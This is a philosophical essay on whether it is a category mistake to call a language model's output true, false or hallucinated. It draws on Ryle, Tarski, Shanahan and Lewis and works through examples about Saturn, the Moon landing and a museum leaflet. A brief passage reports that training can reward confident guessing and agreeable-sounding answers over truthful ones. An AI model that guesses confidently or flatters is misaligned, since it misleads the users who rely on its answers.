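# Is it a category mistake to call a language model's output true, false or hallucinated?

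## The question and the concepts it needs

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models through chat products such as ChatGPT to look things up, draft letters, summarise documents and write code. Much of the output is in declarative sentences, such as "Saturn is the sixth planet from the Sun". Nearly everyone would say that some of these sentences are wrong, and the industry calls the plausible wrong ones "hallucinations". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "instances where a model confidently generates an answer that isn't true".

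Some philosophers and computer scientists think it is a category mistake to call a language model's output true, false or hallucinated. A category mistake ascribes to a thing a property that things of its kind can neither have nor lack, as in "the number two is red". They argue that a language model calculates which words are likely, so asking whether it hallucinates is like asking whether the number two is red, and neither yes nor no would be correct.

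The objection has a stronger and a weaker version. The stronger version holds that the outputs themselves are neither true nor false. On this view, the sentence about Saturn is true when an astronomer writes it but only a pattern of characters when a model produces it. The most direct argument for this version is that the outputs lack literal meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the outputs would need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning, and that models cannot plausibly have such intentions.

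On the weak thesis, a model's output can be false, but it is a category mistake to say that the model erred, lied or hallucinated. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* takes this position, arguing that calling ChatGPT indifferent to the truth is like calling a mathematical function indifferent to its output. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) likewise denies that language models can, strictly speaking, "make mistakes". Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* accepts that ChatGPT's output is sometimes false and objects only to "hallucination" as a metaphor for this.

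The weak thesis is much easier to defend, but much less follows from it. Someone who holds only the weak thesis can still check a chatbot's claims about Saturn against an encyclopaedia. It is also easy to move from one thesis to the other without noticing. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) objects that "hallucination" is a subjective judgement, which a human makes afterwards about the truth or falsity of an output. That may be right, but an output must be true or false for anyone to judge which it is. If the objection works, it counts against the idea that hallucinations come from a special process inside the machine, not against the idea that outputs are true or false.

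### Category mistakes

The term "category mistake" seems to go back to the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Ryle (1949) introduced it with a story in "Descartes' Myth", the opening chapter of *The Concept of Mind*. A foreigner visiting Oxford or Cambridge sees the colleges, libraries, playing fields, museums and offices, then asks where the University is. He thinks the University is another institution like the ones he has seen, when it is the way they all fit together. A child who watches the battalions and batteries of a division march past and then asks when the division will appear makes the same mistake.

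Ryle was mainly interested in category mistakes made by people who use a concept correctly in daily life but go wrong when they theorise about it, rather than by visitors or children who have yet to learn a word. In his example, John Doe can be Richard Roe's friend or enemy, but not the Average Taxpayer's. As long as Doe thinks of the Average Taxpayer as a fellow citizen, he will picture an elusive, ghostly man whom he never meets. Ryle thought Descartes made this sort of mistake in treating the mind as a second thing somehow lodged in the body.

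This is a problem for the comparison with redness. Hardly anyone hears in "the chatbot's answer about Saturn was false" the oddness that anyone can hear in "the number two is red", and felt oddness is the best test available. The philosopher Ofra Magidor, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Category Mistakes*, doubts that anyone has a good definition. A typical dictionary defines a category mistake as assigning to something a quality that can only "properly" go to things of another category. If "properly" means "truly", then "two is odd" counts as a category mistake, since only odd numbers are truly odd, but it is just an arithmetical error. So Magidor identifies category mistakes by their resemblance to the obvious cases. That test initially counts against the strong thesis. Its defenders must have in mind a hidden mistake, like the one Ryle found in Descartes, and they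 need an argument for it, because the comparison with redness is no evidence of one.

Philosophers also disagree about what is wrong with the obvious cases. Ryle himself thought them nonsense. In a passage of 1938, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle* quotes, he described such sentences as "not true or false but" nonsensical, for all their regular grammar. Most of his colleagues agreed, to the point that Arthur Prior complained in 1954 that anyone who thought category mistakes false now counted as a heretic. But the view has difficulties. "John dreamt that the number two is green" is a perfectly good report of a dream, and it is hard to see how it could be if the last five words had no meaning. Or take "the thing I am thinking about is green". It is fine from someone with a pen in mind and odd from someone with the number two in mind, yet the sentence means the same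 on both occasions. One repair is to say that the sentence keeps its meaning but, on the bad occasion, expresses no proposition. (A proposition is what a meaningful declarative sentence says, and different sentences can share one.)

Another repair allows the proposition and denies it a truth value, that is, denies that it is either true or false. Magidor reports an argument by Timothy Williamson against this. It starts from two principles that most people accept:

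- (T) The proposition that p is true exactly when p.
- (F) The proposition that p is false exactly when not-p.

Now suppose that the proposition that p is neither true nor false. Since it isn't true, (T) yields not-p. Since it isn't false, (F) yields not-not-p, which contradicts not-p. One can avoid the contradiction by giving up the principles, and the Liar paradox ("this sentence is false") gives some philosophers a reason to do so, but that is a large concession to make for an account of category mistakes. Someone who grants that a language model's output expresses a proposition, but calls it neither true nor false, faces the same contradiction. The safer form of the strong thesis is that the output expresses no proposition, and this is the form that Hattiangadi and Schoubye need.

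Some philosophers always rejected the view that category mistakes are meaningless. W. V. Quine dismissed it as "just a spontaneous revulsion against silly sentences". If he was right, "the number two is green" is false, so obviously false that nobody could have a reason for asserting it. But "2 + 2 = 5" is obviously false too, and it doesn't sound odd in the same way. And "the number two isn't green" would be true on this account, yet it sounds just as odd as the original sentence.

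The remaining account, which Magidor herself has defended, handles that case better. Someone who says "George stopped smoking" or "George didn't stop smoking" takes for granted that George used to smoke. Linguists call this a presupposition of the sentence. Suppose that "is green" presupposes that its subject has a colour. Then "the number two is green" is just as odd with a "not" added, and "if numbers have colours, then the number two is green" sounds all right because the if-clause supplies the missing presupposition. The presupposition also seems to concern colour in particular rather than a broad type such as "physical object", since a philosopher of perception can say without sounding odd that afterimages have colours as well as physical objects do, and that this one is green. However, "the king of France is bald" has a failed presupposition and isn't a category mistake, so the account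 doesn't isolate what is distinctive about category mistakes.

If Quine was right, showing that "this output is true" is a category mistake would show only that the sentence is false. If Magidor is right, we need to find out what "is true" presupposes about its subject, which is presumably that the subject is, or expresses, something that could be the case or not.

### What sort of thing is true

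Philosophers call whatever is properly true or false a truth-bearer. David's *Theories of truth* sorts the usual candidates into four broad groups: sentences, statements, beliefs and propositions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* uses the example "Saturn is the sixth planet from the Sun". If that sentence is printed three times on a page, there are three sentence tokens, each a particular set of ink marks, but only one sentence type, the pattern they share. The French sentence *Saturne est la sixième planète en partant du Soleil* is a different type but expresses the same proposition. Asserting that proposition means putting it forward as true and becoming answerable for it, while believing it means only taking it to be true.

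Sentence types make poor truth-bearers because the same type can be true in one use and false in another. "I like chocolate" is true when Jack says it and false when Jill does. Tokens avoid this problem, but there are too few of them to cover every truth. A pack of cards can be ordered in roughly 8 × 10^67 ways, and nobody will ever write a sentence about each. Propositions avoid both problems. They also don't depend on what things are called. If English speakers had given the name "Saturn" to another planet, a true English sentence about Saturn could have expressed something false, but the proposition it now expresses would still be true. Critics object that propositions are too abstract and that nobody can say exactly when two sentences express the same one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy still adopts them as the more favoured option.

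Now let a chatbot produce the sentence about Saturn. There is certainly a token, in patches of light on a screen, and there is a type. Whether there is also an assertion is doubtful, and whether there is a belief is more doubtful still. Those doubts are the home ground of the weak thesis. But if the token expresses the proposition that Saturn is the sixth planet from the Sun, then something true is on the screen, whatever one thinks about the model. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the condition neatly. The output "Paris" is in itself a string of five letters, and one must map it to the proposition that Paris is the capital of France before one can assess its truth. The strong thesis then turns on whether anything entitles a reader to make that mapping. (Nobody thinks that every output is truth-apt, meaning capable of being true or false. Questions and requests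 aren't, whoever writes them.)

The Polish logician Alfred Tarski gave the standard statement of what the truth of a sentence comes to:

"Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

In "'Snow is white' is true if and only if snow is white", the left side is about a sentence and the right side is about snow. Someone who knows no German can therefore learn something from being told that "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Deflationary Theory of Truth* describes the deflationist view that instances of this schema capture roughly everything significant about truth. Other philosophers want to add something, such as a relation of correspondence between propositions and facts.

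The right side of the schema doesn't mention who produced the sentence, or how, or why. This is the shortest argument against the strong thesis, and a good one, but the schema applies only to sentences that mean something, and a defender of the strong thesis denies that a model's outputs do.

### Truth, validity and soundness

Russ Abbott, an emeritus professor of computer science, wrote a blunt reply to OpenAI, *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*. He objects that developers train language models to produce fluent language and not "valid statements", by which he means true ones. Logicians distinguish the two words. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Basic Logic Terminology* teaches students that sentences are true or false and arguments are valid or invalid, never the reverse. By that rule, "valid statement" is itself a small, harmless category mistake.

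An argument is valid, in the definition of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are in fact true. Pryor, in *Vocabulary Describing Arguments*, has an example of the one without the other:

1. All cats are reptiles.
2. Bugs Bunny is a cat.
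3. So Bugs Bunny is a reptile.

The argument is valid, because if both premises were true, the conclusion would have to be true as well. But it isn't sound, because both premises are false, and the conclusion is false too. Similarly, a sentence in a model's output may fit everything before it and still be wrong about the world.

### How a model produces a sentence

A language model works with tokens, which here means pieces of text: words, parts of words, single characters, punctuation marks. (The philosophers' "sentence token" is unrelated.) The context is all the text that the model has before it when it produces its next words. From the context the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

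probability of token i = exp(score of i / T) ÷ the sum of exp(score of j / T) over all tokens j

T is the "temperature", a setting the operator chooses. Suppose the context is "Saturn is the" and the vocabulary has only four tokens. The scores below are invented.

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| sixth | 3 | 0.644 | 0.865 |
| second | 2 | 0.237 | 0.117 |
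| fifth | 1 | 0.087 | 0.016 |
| Roman | 0 | 0.032 | 0.002 |

The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the model again for the next. A lower temperature makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its steps. If "planet from the Sun" follows with probability 0.8 after either "sixth" or "fifth", then at T = 1 the true sentence comes out in about 52 runs out of a hundred (0.644 × 0.8) and the false one, that Saturn is the fifth planet from the Sun, in about 7 (0.087 × 0.8). The procedure is the same in both cases, and producing the false sentence involves no malfunction.

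The 0.644 is the probability that "sixth" is the next token, not the model's confidence that Saturn is the sixth planet. "Second" gets 0.237, and a sentence that starts that way could well continue "largest planet in the Solar System". Both propositions are true, even though only one of the two tokens can come next. When the token is drawn, the text is still a fragment, so it can't yet be true or false.

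The scores come from training. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large amount of text and adjusts its internal numbers so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. If the training text has "sixth" at this point, the penalty is −ln 0.644, or about 0.44. If a careless author wrote "fifth", the penalty is −ln 0.087, or about 2.44, and the adjustment makes "fifth" more probable. No label marks the careless author's sentence as false, and OpenAI and Abbott agree on this.

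Abbott concludes that there is no reason to expect such a system to tell true statements from false ones. He compares it to a 3D printer, which can make an exquisitely detailed object without being able to determine whether the object suits its purpose. The comparison has some force as an argument about the model, but it counts against the strong thesis, because a printed bracket either holds the shelf or doesn't, whatever the printer can detect. Abbott soon retreated on a related point, telling a mailing list that he had been "much too insistent" that models don't understand the text they handle (Abbott, 2025). He softened his view after ChatGPT claimed to show what would remain of a short story about rotten fruit after encoding and decoding, and produced a fair summary. This is thin evidence, since ChatGPT had told him that it had no tools for the encoding he asked for. Abbott himself added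 the caveat "if ChatGPT can be believed".

### Further training and tools

A base model has only been through pretraining. Most products in 2026 run on assistant models, which developers make by training a base model further to answer users. Typically they give it examples of good answers, then have people or other software grade the answers it produces, and adjust it so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In mathematics and programming, the grade can depend on whether the result is correct or the code passes its tests. Many assistant models also write out their working before they answer, and this working becomes part of the context for the answer. OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less, especially when it reasoned this way. Grading can also do harm. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Vempala, 2025) points out that training rewards confident guessing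 when "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer.

Tools change the model's context instead. A search tool adds documents to it, which makes words that agree with them more probable. *The Hallucination Problem* (2024), from CASMI, a research centre at Northwestern University, compares the model to a skilled copywriter whose press releases are full of errors, and argues that better facts will help but more training won't. That understates how much training can help, but supplying facts through search is now routine. An assistant model may also run a program or send a proof to a checker, then continue from the result.

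So Abbott's description of the training fits a base model but no longer fits the products most people use, whose training sometimes rewards correct answers. This weakens his argument more than it weakens the strong thesis, because Hattiangadi and Schoubye rest their case on intentions. A model with a search engine and better scores on mathematics tests doesn't obviously have more intentions than a base model.

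## The Moon-landing prompt: is calling it true a category mistake?

A language model given the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argues that people who type this prompt are really asking which words are most likely to follow it, given the statistics of the vast public corpus of English text, although they think they are asking who first walked on the Moon. He treats "Twinkle twinkle" the same way. The model will most likely respond with "little star", and the only fact at issue is that these words occur in a familiar rhyme.

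Shanahan doesn't hold the strong thesis, though this sounds like it. He goes on to say that the real world is ultimately what makes the Armstrong answer true. The Moon is a real object, Armstrong was a real person, and his walk is a fact about the physical world, whereas Shanahan's prompt about Frodo Baggins concerns facts about an imaginary one. His point is that the model generates likely words in every case, so users have to keep track of these differences themselves.

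Swapping one question for the other wouldn't get rid of truth, because "Which words are likely to follow?" has right and wrong answers too. Shanahan himself calls "little star" an accurate one. The two questions can also have different right answers. For example, "the Great Wall of China" is a likely continuation of "The only man-made structure visible from the Moon is", because people have repeated the story so often, but the resulting sentence is false. The output is correct when read as a report on English usage and false when read as a sentence about the Great Wall, which is what most users want to know about. I can't see a category mistake in either verdict.

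The software doesn't quite answer the question about likely words either. In the Saturn example, it drew a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would sometimes draw an improbable one. That would be a wrong answer to "which words are most likely?", even though the program had run exactly as its operator set it to. So "asking the model a question" is as much a figure of speech on Shanahan's reading as on the ordinary one.

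### Burundi and Shanahan's category mistake

Shanahan does use the phrase "category mistake", but in discussing whether a language model knows things, not whether its output is true. In his example, Alice asks Bob which country is to the south of Rwanda, and Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. Bob is often wrong about such things, so Alice also asks BOT, an imaginary question-answering system based on a language model, and gets the same answer. She might then say that Bob and BOT both knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda. Shanahan asks whether "know" has the same sense in the two cases.

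Bob understands that a person has asked him something and that his answer will affect what she believes. He could check his answer in a book or with someone who knows the region. BOT consists of a language model and some software that manages the conversation. The software puts a short script before Alice's question, in which a user asks easy questions and a "clever and knowledgeable AI agent" answers them. Alice's question becomes the next line of the script, and the model continues from there. The script helps because the training text includes many plays and film scripts, where an answer commonly follows a question in this format.

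Shanahan grants, for the sake of argument, that the model knows which words tend to follow which. But knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" isn't the same as knowing that Burundi is to the south of Rwanda, and he calls confusing the two "a profound category mistake". He tests this with a nursery rhyme. Knowing that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle" can't be the same as knowing that twinkle twinkle little, because the second phrase makes no sense.

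So the mistake concerns knowledge. Shanahan doesn't say it's a mistake to call BOT's answer true, and he explicitly takes no position on whether a model's words have meaning. His story assumes the answer is the kind of thing that can be right, since Alice consults BOT to check Bob.

He also restricts the charge to what he calls the bare-bones model, the trained network without the software around it. He says the idea that the whole dialogue system has beliefs at least makes sense, and that "there is no category error here". He still thinks BOT has no beliefs, but on his account "BOT believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda" is simply false, as "Bob has a sister" would be if Bob had none, rather than a category error like "the number two is red".

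The nursery rhyme proves less than one might expect. It shows that knowledge of word order and knowledge of facts are different things, because one can have the first where there is no fact to know. It doesn't show that something with the first must lack the second in cases like Burundi, where there is a fact. For that Shanahan needs a separate argument, which is that the bare model has no access to any external reality against which its words might be measured. He compares it to an encyclopaedia, which contains knowledge without knowing anything, so that "Wikipedia knew that Burundi was south of Rwanda" would be a figure of speech. This comparison doesn't help the strong thesis either. Wikipedia has no beliefs, but its sentence about Burundi is true. (A defender of the strong thesis will answer that people wrote the sentence and meant something by it, which is a point about meaning rather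 than about knowledge.)

### What exactly cannot be false

The comparison with "the number two is red" is hard to assess until we know what corresponds to the number two. It could be the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the process of drawing tokens, the marks on the screen, or the proposition a reader takes from them.

We can test for a category mistake by adding "not". A category mistake stays odd, whereas an ordinary falsehood becomes an ordinary truth. Category mistakes also stay odd in other constructions, such as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example "either the number two is blue or it is prime". Suppose a chatbot has named Buzz Aldrin as the first person on the Moon. The verdicts below rest on how the sentences sound, but I doubt many readers will dispute them.

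| Subject | "... is false" | "... isn't false" |
|---|---|---|
| These weights | odd | odd |
| The drawing of that token | odd | odd |
| The shape of those letters | odd | odd |
| The last sentence on the screen | fine | fine |
| The claim that Aldrin was first | fine | fine |

The comparison holds for the weights. A statistician might call them inaccurate, meaning the probabilities they yield don't match the way people write, but that isn't an error about the Moon. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, distinguishes the distribution a model has learned from the samples people see. The distribution may give some probability to "Neil Armstrong" and some to "Buzz Aldrin". Neither probability is a claim, and there is no sentence that could be false until the software draws a sample.

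Drawing a token can be fast or random, but it can't be false. We can call the whole process reliable or unreliable, but we usually mean by this how much of its output is true. Someone who thinks truth doesn't apply to the outputs should therefore object to "unreliable" as much as to "false", and few critics of language models would want to stop calling them unreliable.

The marks on the screen are a less simple case. Saying "That is false" while pointing at a screen is fine if "that" refers to what the sentence says, but odd if it refers to the typeface. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* describes two ways a person can arrive at a true or false proposition about how the world might be. The person can consult human-made content and interpret it, or prompt a model and interpret its output. If the model's output has no truth value until someone interprets it, the same is true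 of the ink on a page of an encyclopaedia.

People who make the comparison with redness may therefore mean different things by it. Some may mean only that truth applies to the words and not to whatever produced them. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* seems to take this view. It recommends treating language models as formal systems, like Turing machines or generative grammars (sets of rules that produce the sentences of a language). I think this is reasonable, but a grammar of English produces both "snow is white" and "snow is black", and the second is false even though the grammar has no beliefs about snow.

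Others mean that truth applies but the process doesn't aim at it. According to the Scientific American essay, ChatGPT never tries to represent the world and is bullshitting "even when it says true things". Abbott makes a similar point with the 3D printer comparison. Evidence can count for or against this claim about the machine, but the claim has no bearing on whether the output is true, just as the printer's limits had no bearing on whether the bracket held the shelf.

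The strong thesis is that truth doesn't apply even to the sentence. The table doesn't support that view, but it can seem to if the model and the sentence are confused. Someone hears that a language model can no more be true or false than a number can be red, agrees because they are thinking of the weights, and then applies the same conclusion to the sentence.

### Loose talk and the truth schema

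A defender of the strong thesis can reply that ordinary talk is loose. Shanahan points out that people happily say that a watch hasn't noticed the clocks changing, or that a phone is mistaken about where it is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of talking the intentional stance, which means interpreting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it were a rational agent. "My phone thinks we're in the car park" sounds fine without being literally correct, and "the chatbot's answer is false" might too. This reply is fair, so the test with "not" can't settle the matter alone.

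But people usually take loose talk back when questioned about it. If you ask the phone's owner whether the phone really thinks anything, she will probably say no, it has just put the dot in the wrong place. As Shanahan remarks, no one takes such talk seriously enough to ask their watch to get it right next time. But if you ask someone whether the answer "Buzz Aldrin" is really false, she won't switch to a more careful description; she will say that Armstrong stepped out first.

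The defender could put her point more carefully by saying that the output *would be* false if a person had written it. That would explain why the loose talk is so useful, since we would check the sentence the same way whether a person or a model wrote it. But it has the strange result that the Armstrong sentence goes from having no truth value to being true when a student copies it from a chatbot into an essay, even though neither the words nor the facts about the Moon landing have changed. The defender has to say that the student added a meaning the sentence lacked before.

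There is a more direct argument, which doesn't depend on how anything sounds. Suppose a chatbot produces "Neil Armstrong was the first person to walk on the Moon" and a reader agrees with it. She then accepts the first of these, and Tarski's schema gives her the second:

1. Neil Armstrong was the first person to walk on the Moon.
2. "Neil Armstrong was the first person to walk on the Moon" is true if and only if Neil Armstrong was the first person to walk on the Moon.

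It follows that the sentence is true. The strong thesis would require her to endorse the sentence but decline to call it true, and she can't do both. Likewise, someone who rejects the sentence about Aldrin must call it false, by the matching principle for "false". Someone who doesn't know who was first can't say whether either sentence is true or false, but he can still wonder, whereas nobody wonders about a category mistake such as whether the number two is red.

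The defender's only reply is that the sentence quoted in the second line is a sentence of the reader's own English, and that the output on the screen merely has the same spelling. On this view, the reader used the output as a prompt for a thought of her own and never agreed with the output itself. This is consistent, but it assumes that the output doesn't mean what the same words ordinarily mean. Neither the comparison with redness nor the facts about token prediction establish that, so the defender needs an argument about meaning, such as the one Hattiangadi and Schoubye give.

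The argument from the schema also works easily because the Armstrong sentence means the same thing whoever produces it. It is harder to apply to "I have checked three encyclopaedias", because a reader can't adopt that sentence as her own without changing who it is about. Before she can judge it, she has to decide what "I" refers to when a chatbot produces it. I think this leaves the defender a little more room to argue about a chatbot's sentences about itself, but no more room to argue about the Moon landing.

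### The dispute over "only"

The comparison with redness gets much of its appeal from the word "only" or "just". If a model only predicts the next token, it can seem as unrelated to the Moon as a number is to colour.

van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, answer Shanahan on this point, using the prompt "The capital city of the Netherlands is". They accept that the training objective is simple. Their objection is that a model, in getting better at predicting words, develops ways of representing its input that nobody explicitly trained it to have. It can come to represent syntax, so that "of the Netherlands" gives information about "the capital city". It also represents words as points in a mathematical space, where "Amsterdam" and "the Netherlands" are likely to stand in some regular relation. Either could help it reach "Amsterdam". The paper admits that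 a model needn't represent this particular sentence in these ways, and it doesn't claim that the model really understands anything. It does show that one can't infer from a simple objective that whatever meets the objective is simple.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, ask why someone who says that a language model only predicts tokens doesn't say instead that it only does linear algebra. Their answer is that developers adjusted the model's numbers *in order to* predict tokens, and what a thing is designed to do helps to make it what it is. But then later training should count too. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner. After children played with it, the manufacturer began to sell it as a toy and refine it for that purpose, with colours and moulds, so now it is a toy. WD-40 was designed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant,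 but its makers don't seem to have changed the basic product for that use, so the paper argues that it is still just a water displacer. Developers train assistant models further to answer questions and give advice, which makes them more like Play-Doh.

I find this convincing but incomplete, because it also matters what the further training rewards. The paper's examples include answers that satisfy the user and answers that are agreeable in tone. Such training may well turn a token predictor into something that answers questions without making it truthful.

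The paper also argues that token prediction doesn't explain why a model does well on some questions and badly on others. A system trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice would both predict tokens. The first would be good on who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s and bad on how to whisk an egg, but token prediction can't explain why, because the second system does it too. The same applies to true and false outputs. A model predicts tokens both when it gives the right answer about Armstrong and when it gives a wrong one about somebody else, so to explain the difference we need to know more about the model or its training text.

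*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) argues mathematically that a system that picks one token at a time need not lose track of the whole. Generating a document token by token is statistically equivalent to generating the whole document at once. The paper shows that if a test can tell a model's next *k* tokens from the next *k* tokens of real text, one can use that test to improve the model's next-token predictions. If a model's predictions leave little room for improvement, its output must therefore be hard to distinguish from real text over longer stretches too.

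Suppose a model's biographies had people dying before they were born more often than real biographies do. A program could detect this, which would show that the model's token predictions could still be improved. So "only next-token prediction" doesn't mean "only local fluency". But the result guarantees only a resemblance to the training text, and if that text repeats the story about the Great Wall, a model that resembles it perfectly will repeat it too.

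Shanahan has since moved towards his critics, or at least away from the position they attributed to him. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, denies that he ever meant "just a next token predictor" as a claim about what such systems ultimately are. He had written that many tasks demanding intelligence can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and he now thinks "cast as" would have been better. As he explains it, his claim that language models don't literally have beliefs is much milder than "profound category mistake" suggests. He wants readers to take it as shorthand for saying that it isn't always appropriate to apply the word "belief" to what a model says, even where it would be if a person said the same thing.

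### The model and the system around it

"Statistical text generator" is still a fair description of the model itself. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a language model as a machine that predicts the next token, and calls the art of getting such models to solve specific tasks "harness engineering". Whether the phrase "statistical text generator" also describes a product with search and other tools is a separate question. Shanahan insisted on this distinction in 2022, complaining that people had begun to use "large language model" for both the model and the systems built around it.

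Suppose Alice puts her question to a present-day assistant with a search tool. The model produces text that the surrounding software recognises as a search request. The software runs the search and adds the results to the context, and the model then produces "Burundi is to the south of Rwanda". As Lin stresses, the model has predicted tokens at every step, but the answer now depends on a page outside the model and might well have been different if the page were different. According to Lin, people who call such a system "just autocomplete" confuse how developers trained a base model with how a deployed system behaves.

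Lin finds the same confusion in the Association for Psychological Science's publishing policy, which warns that language models can generate content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin objects that this treats being driven by language and being scientifically plausible as opposites, and would rather ask which prompts and tools someone used and how they checked the content against primary sources. The warning seems reasonable to me for a model working without tools. Both the association and Lin assume that the content can be right or wrong about psychology.

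The difference between the model and the system matters more for belief. Shanahan ranks systems by how comfortably the word "belief" fits them. The bare model is at the bottom because it does nothing until someone builds it into something else. A simple chatbot ranks next because it at least has behaviour. But it can't look to check whether a nearby pot is full of water, and Shanahan thinks the word "belief" originally belongs to situations where people look, find something out and adjust what they say. Above the chatbot are systems that take in images, then systems that can retrieve web pages or run code, and finally systems with a robot's body or a virtual one. He says we need less caution about using "belief" at each step. Many assistants in 2026 take images, search the web and run code, so they are well above the simple chatbot on this scale, though Shanahan doesn't say at what point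 the word would need no caveats.

A scale of this kind fits badly with the comparison to redness. Adding a camera or a search engine to a chatbot can make it somewhat more appropriate to say that it believes something, but nothing we could add to the number two would make it somewhat more appropriate to call it red. The truth of the answer doesn't depend on the scale at all. BOT's answer that Burundi is to the south of Rwanda was true even though BOT had no camera or search engine.

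## A novel, a document and a proof: validity in context, soundness in the world

A model can summarise a document full of mistakes exactly as its user asked and still produce false sentences. We need two standards to describe such cases. An output has validity in context if its context supports it, whether or not the context is true. It has soundness in the world if its context both supports it and is true. The terms come from the distinction in logic between valid and sound arguments.

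### The novel

Another of Shanahan's prompts is "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to", which the model completes with "the Shire". This fails as history because Frodo never existed, and Shanahan remarks that there is no point in looking for his descendants in Surrey. But "the Shire" is still a better answer than "Mordor", as readers of *The Lord of the Rings* can confirm.

The philosopher David Lewis gave the best-known account of the difference in "Truth in Fiction" (1978). On his view, "Frodo returned to the Shire" is usually short for "In *The Lord of the Rings*, Frodo returned to the Shire". The longer sentence is true because it needs only a real book, whereas the shorter one, taken literally, would need a real Frodo.

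A story can make something true without stating it. Conan Doyle never wrote that Sherlock Holmes lacks a third nostril, but in the stories he does lack one. Lewis therefore considers possible worlds (complete ways things might have been) in which somebody tells the story as known fact. In some of them Holmes has a third nostril that the narrator never mentions, but those worlds are needlessly unlike ours. Lewis's definition runs roughly as follows:

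"In story f, p" is true if and only if, among the worlds where a narrator tells f as known fact, some world where p is true differs less from the actual world than any world where p is not true.

In a second version, Lewis measures the difference from what people generally believed where the story came from, so a later scientific discovery can't change the story's plot.

Some questions about a story have no answer, such as whether Holmes had an even number of hairs on his head when he met Watson. The number is even in some of the closest worlds and odd in others, so it isn't true in the stories that it was even, and it isn't true that it was odd. A model that answered "even" would produce a sentence with no truth value in the fiction, but so would a human fan. The gap comes from the stories, not from who is answering, so it doesn't support the strong thesis that every model output lacks a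 truth value. It doesn't lead to Williamson's contradiction either, because "in the stories, the number was even" and "in the stories, the number was odd" are both false.

A continuation of a novel, unlike a report on one, only has to be consistent with the existing text, not supported by it. Suppose a novelist gives an assistant her first ten chapters and asks for the next scene, and the model writes "Marta opened the drawer and found her brother's letter". Nothing in the ten chapters supports this sentence, and nothing needs to, because she asked for something new. If she keeps it, it helps determine what is true in her story. But if chapter two says that Marta is an only child, the sentence contradicts the text and is a mistake.

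Lewis's account needs a storyteller who pretends to recount what he knows, and it is doubtful whether a model pretends anything. Here the novelist can fill that role by making the sentence part of her book. A story that a model produces and nobody adopts is a harder case for Lewis's account.

### The document

Now suppose a user gives an assistant a museum leaflet to summarise. The leaflet reads: "Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1968. Neil Armstrong was the first person to step out. The last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1971." Both dates are a year too early. If the model repeats the first one, its output is faithful to the leaflet and false of the world. There are four possible combinations:

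| Output | Does the leaflet support it? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong was the first person to step out. | yes | yes |
| Apollo 11 landed in July 1968. | yes | no |
| Apollo 11 landed in July 1969. | no | yes |
| Apollo 11 landed in July 1970. | no | no |

The best output depends on what the user wants. Someone checking which date the leaflet gives needs the second, and someone who wants to know when the landing happened needs the third. A good assistant might say that the leaflet gives July 1968 but the landing was in July 1969.

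The first output is sound, because the line in the leaflet that supports it is true. But an output can have the leaflet's support and be true without being sound. For example, "The last crew left the Moon more than three years after the first landing" follows from the leaflet's two dates. It is also true, since the real dates were July 1969 and December 1972. But both of the leaflet's dates are wrong, and a reader who relied on them would be right by luck, because the errors cancel out.

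The sentence about July 1968 is true when it begins with "According to the leaflet", which works much like Lewis's "In the novel". People leave out both phrases, with different results. When they hear that Frodo returned to the Shire, they know it's a story and don't take the Shire for a real place. But someone who reads only the summary of the leaflet may have no way to tell that the date comes from the museum, and she may well believe it.

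### Supported or merely likely

People also call an output valid in its context when they mean only that it is a likely continuation. (OpenAI's researchers use "valid output" differently, for a plausible output that contains no error.) But an output can be likely without being supported by the context, as the leaflet shows. Suppose that the user adds "In which year did Apollo 11 land?" and the model gives "1968" a probability of 0.55 and "1969" a probability of 0.40. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is credible because the training text must have paired Apollo 11 with 1969 many times. The software will then answer "1969" in about forty runs out of a hundred, and although that answer is quite likely, the leaflet contradicts it. If the training text had a slightly stronger influence, "1969" would be more likely than "1968".

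The Frodo prompt is an even clearer case, because a reader who had never heard of Tolkien couldn't work out "the Shire" from its nine words. The training text makes that answer likely, and it is true in the novel, but it isn't valid in context unless the context includes the relevant part of the novel.

Likelihood also differs from support more generally, because it belongs to a string of words, whereas support belongs to what the words say. "Apollo 11 landed in July 1968" and "It was in the July of 1968 that Apollo 11 touched down" express the same proposition, so the leaflet supports them equally, but a model will probably give the second string a much lower probability. Every particular wording of a long summary is very improbable simply because the model generates it in so many steps, which is no reason to think the summary unfaithful.

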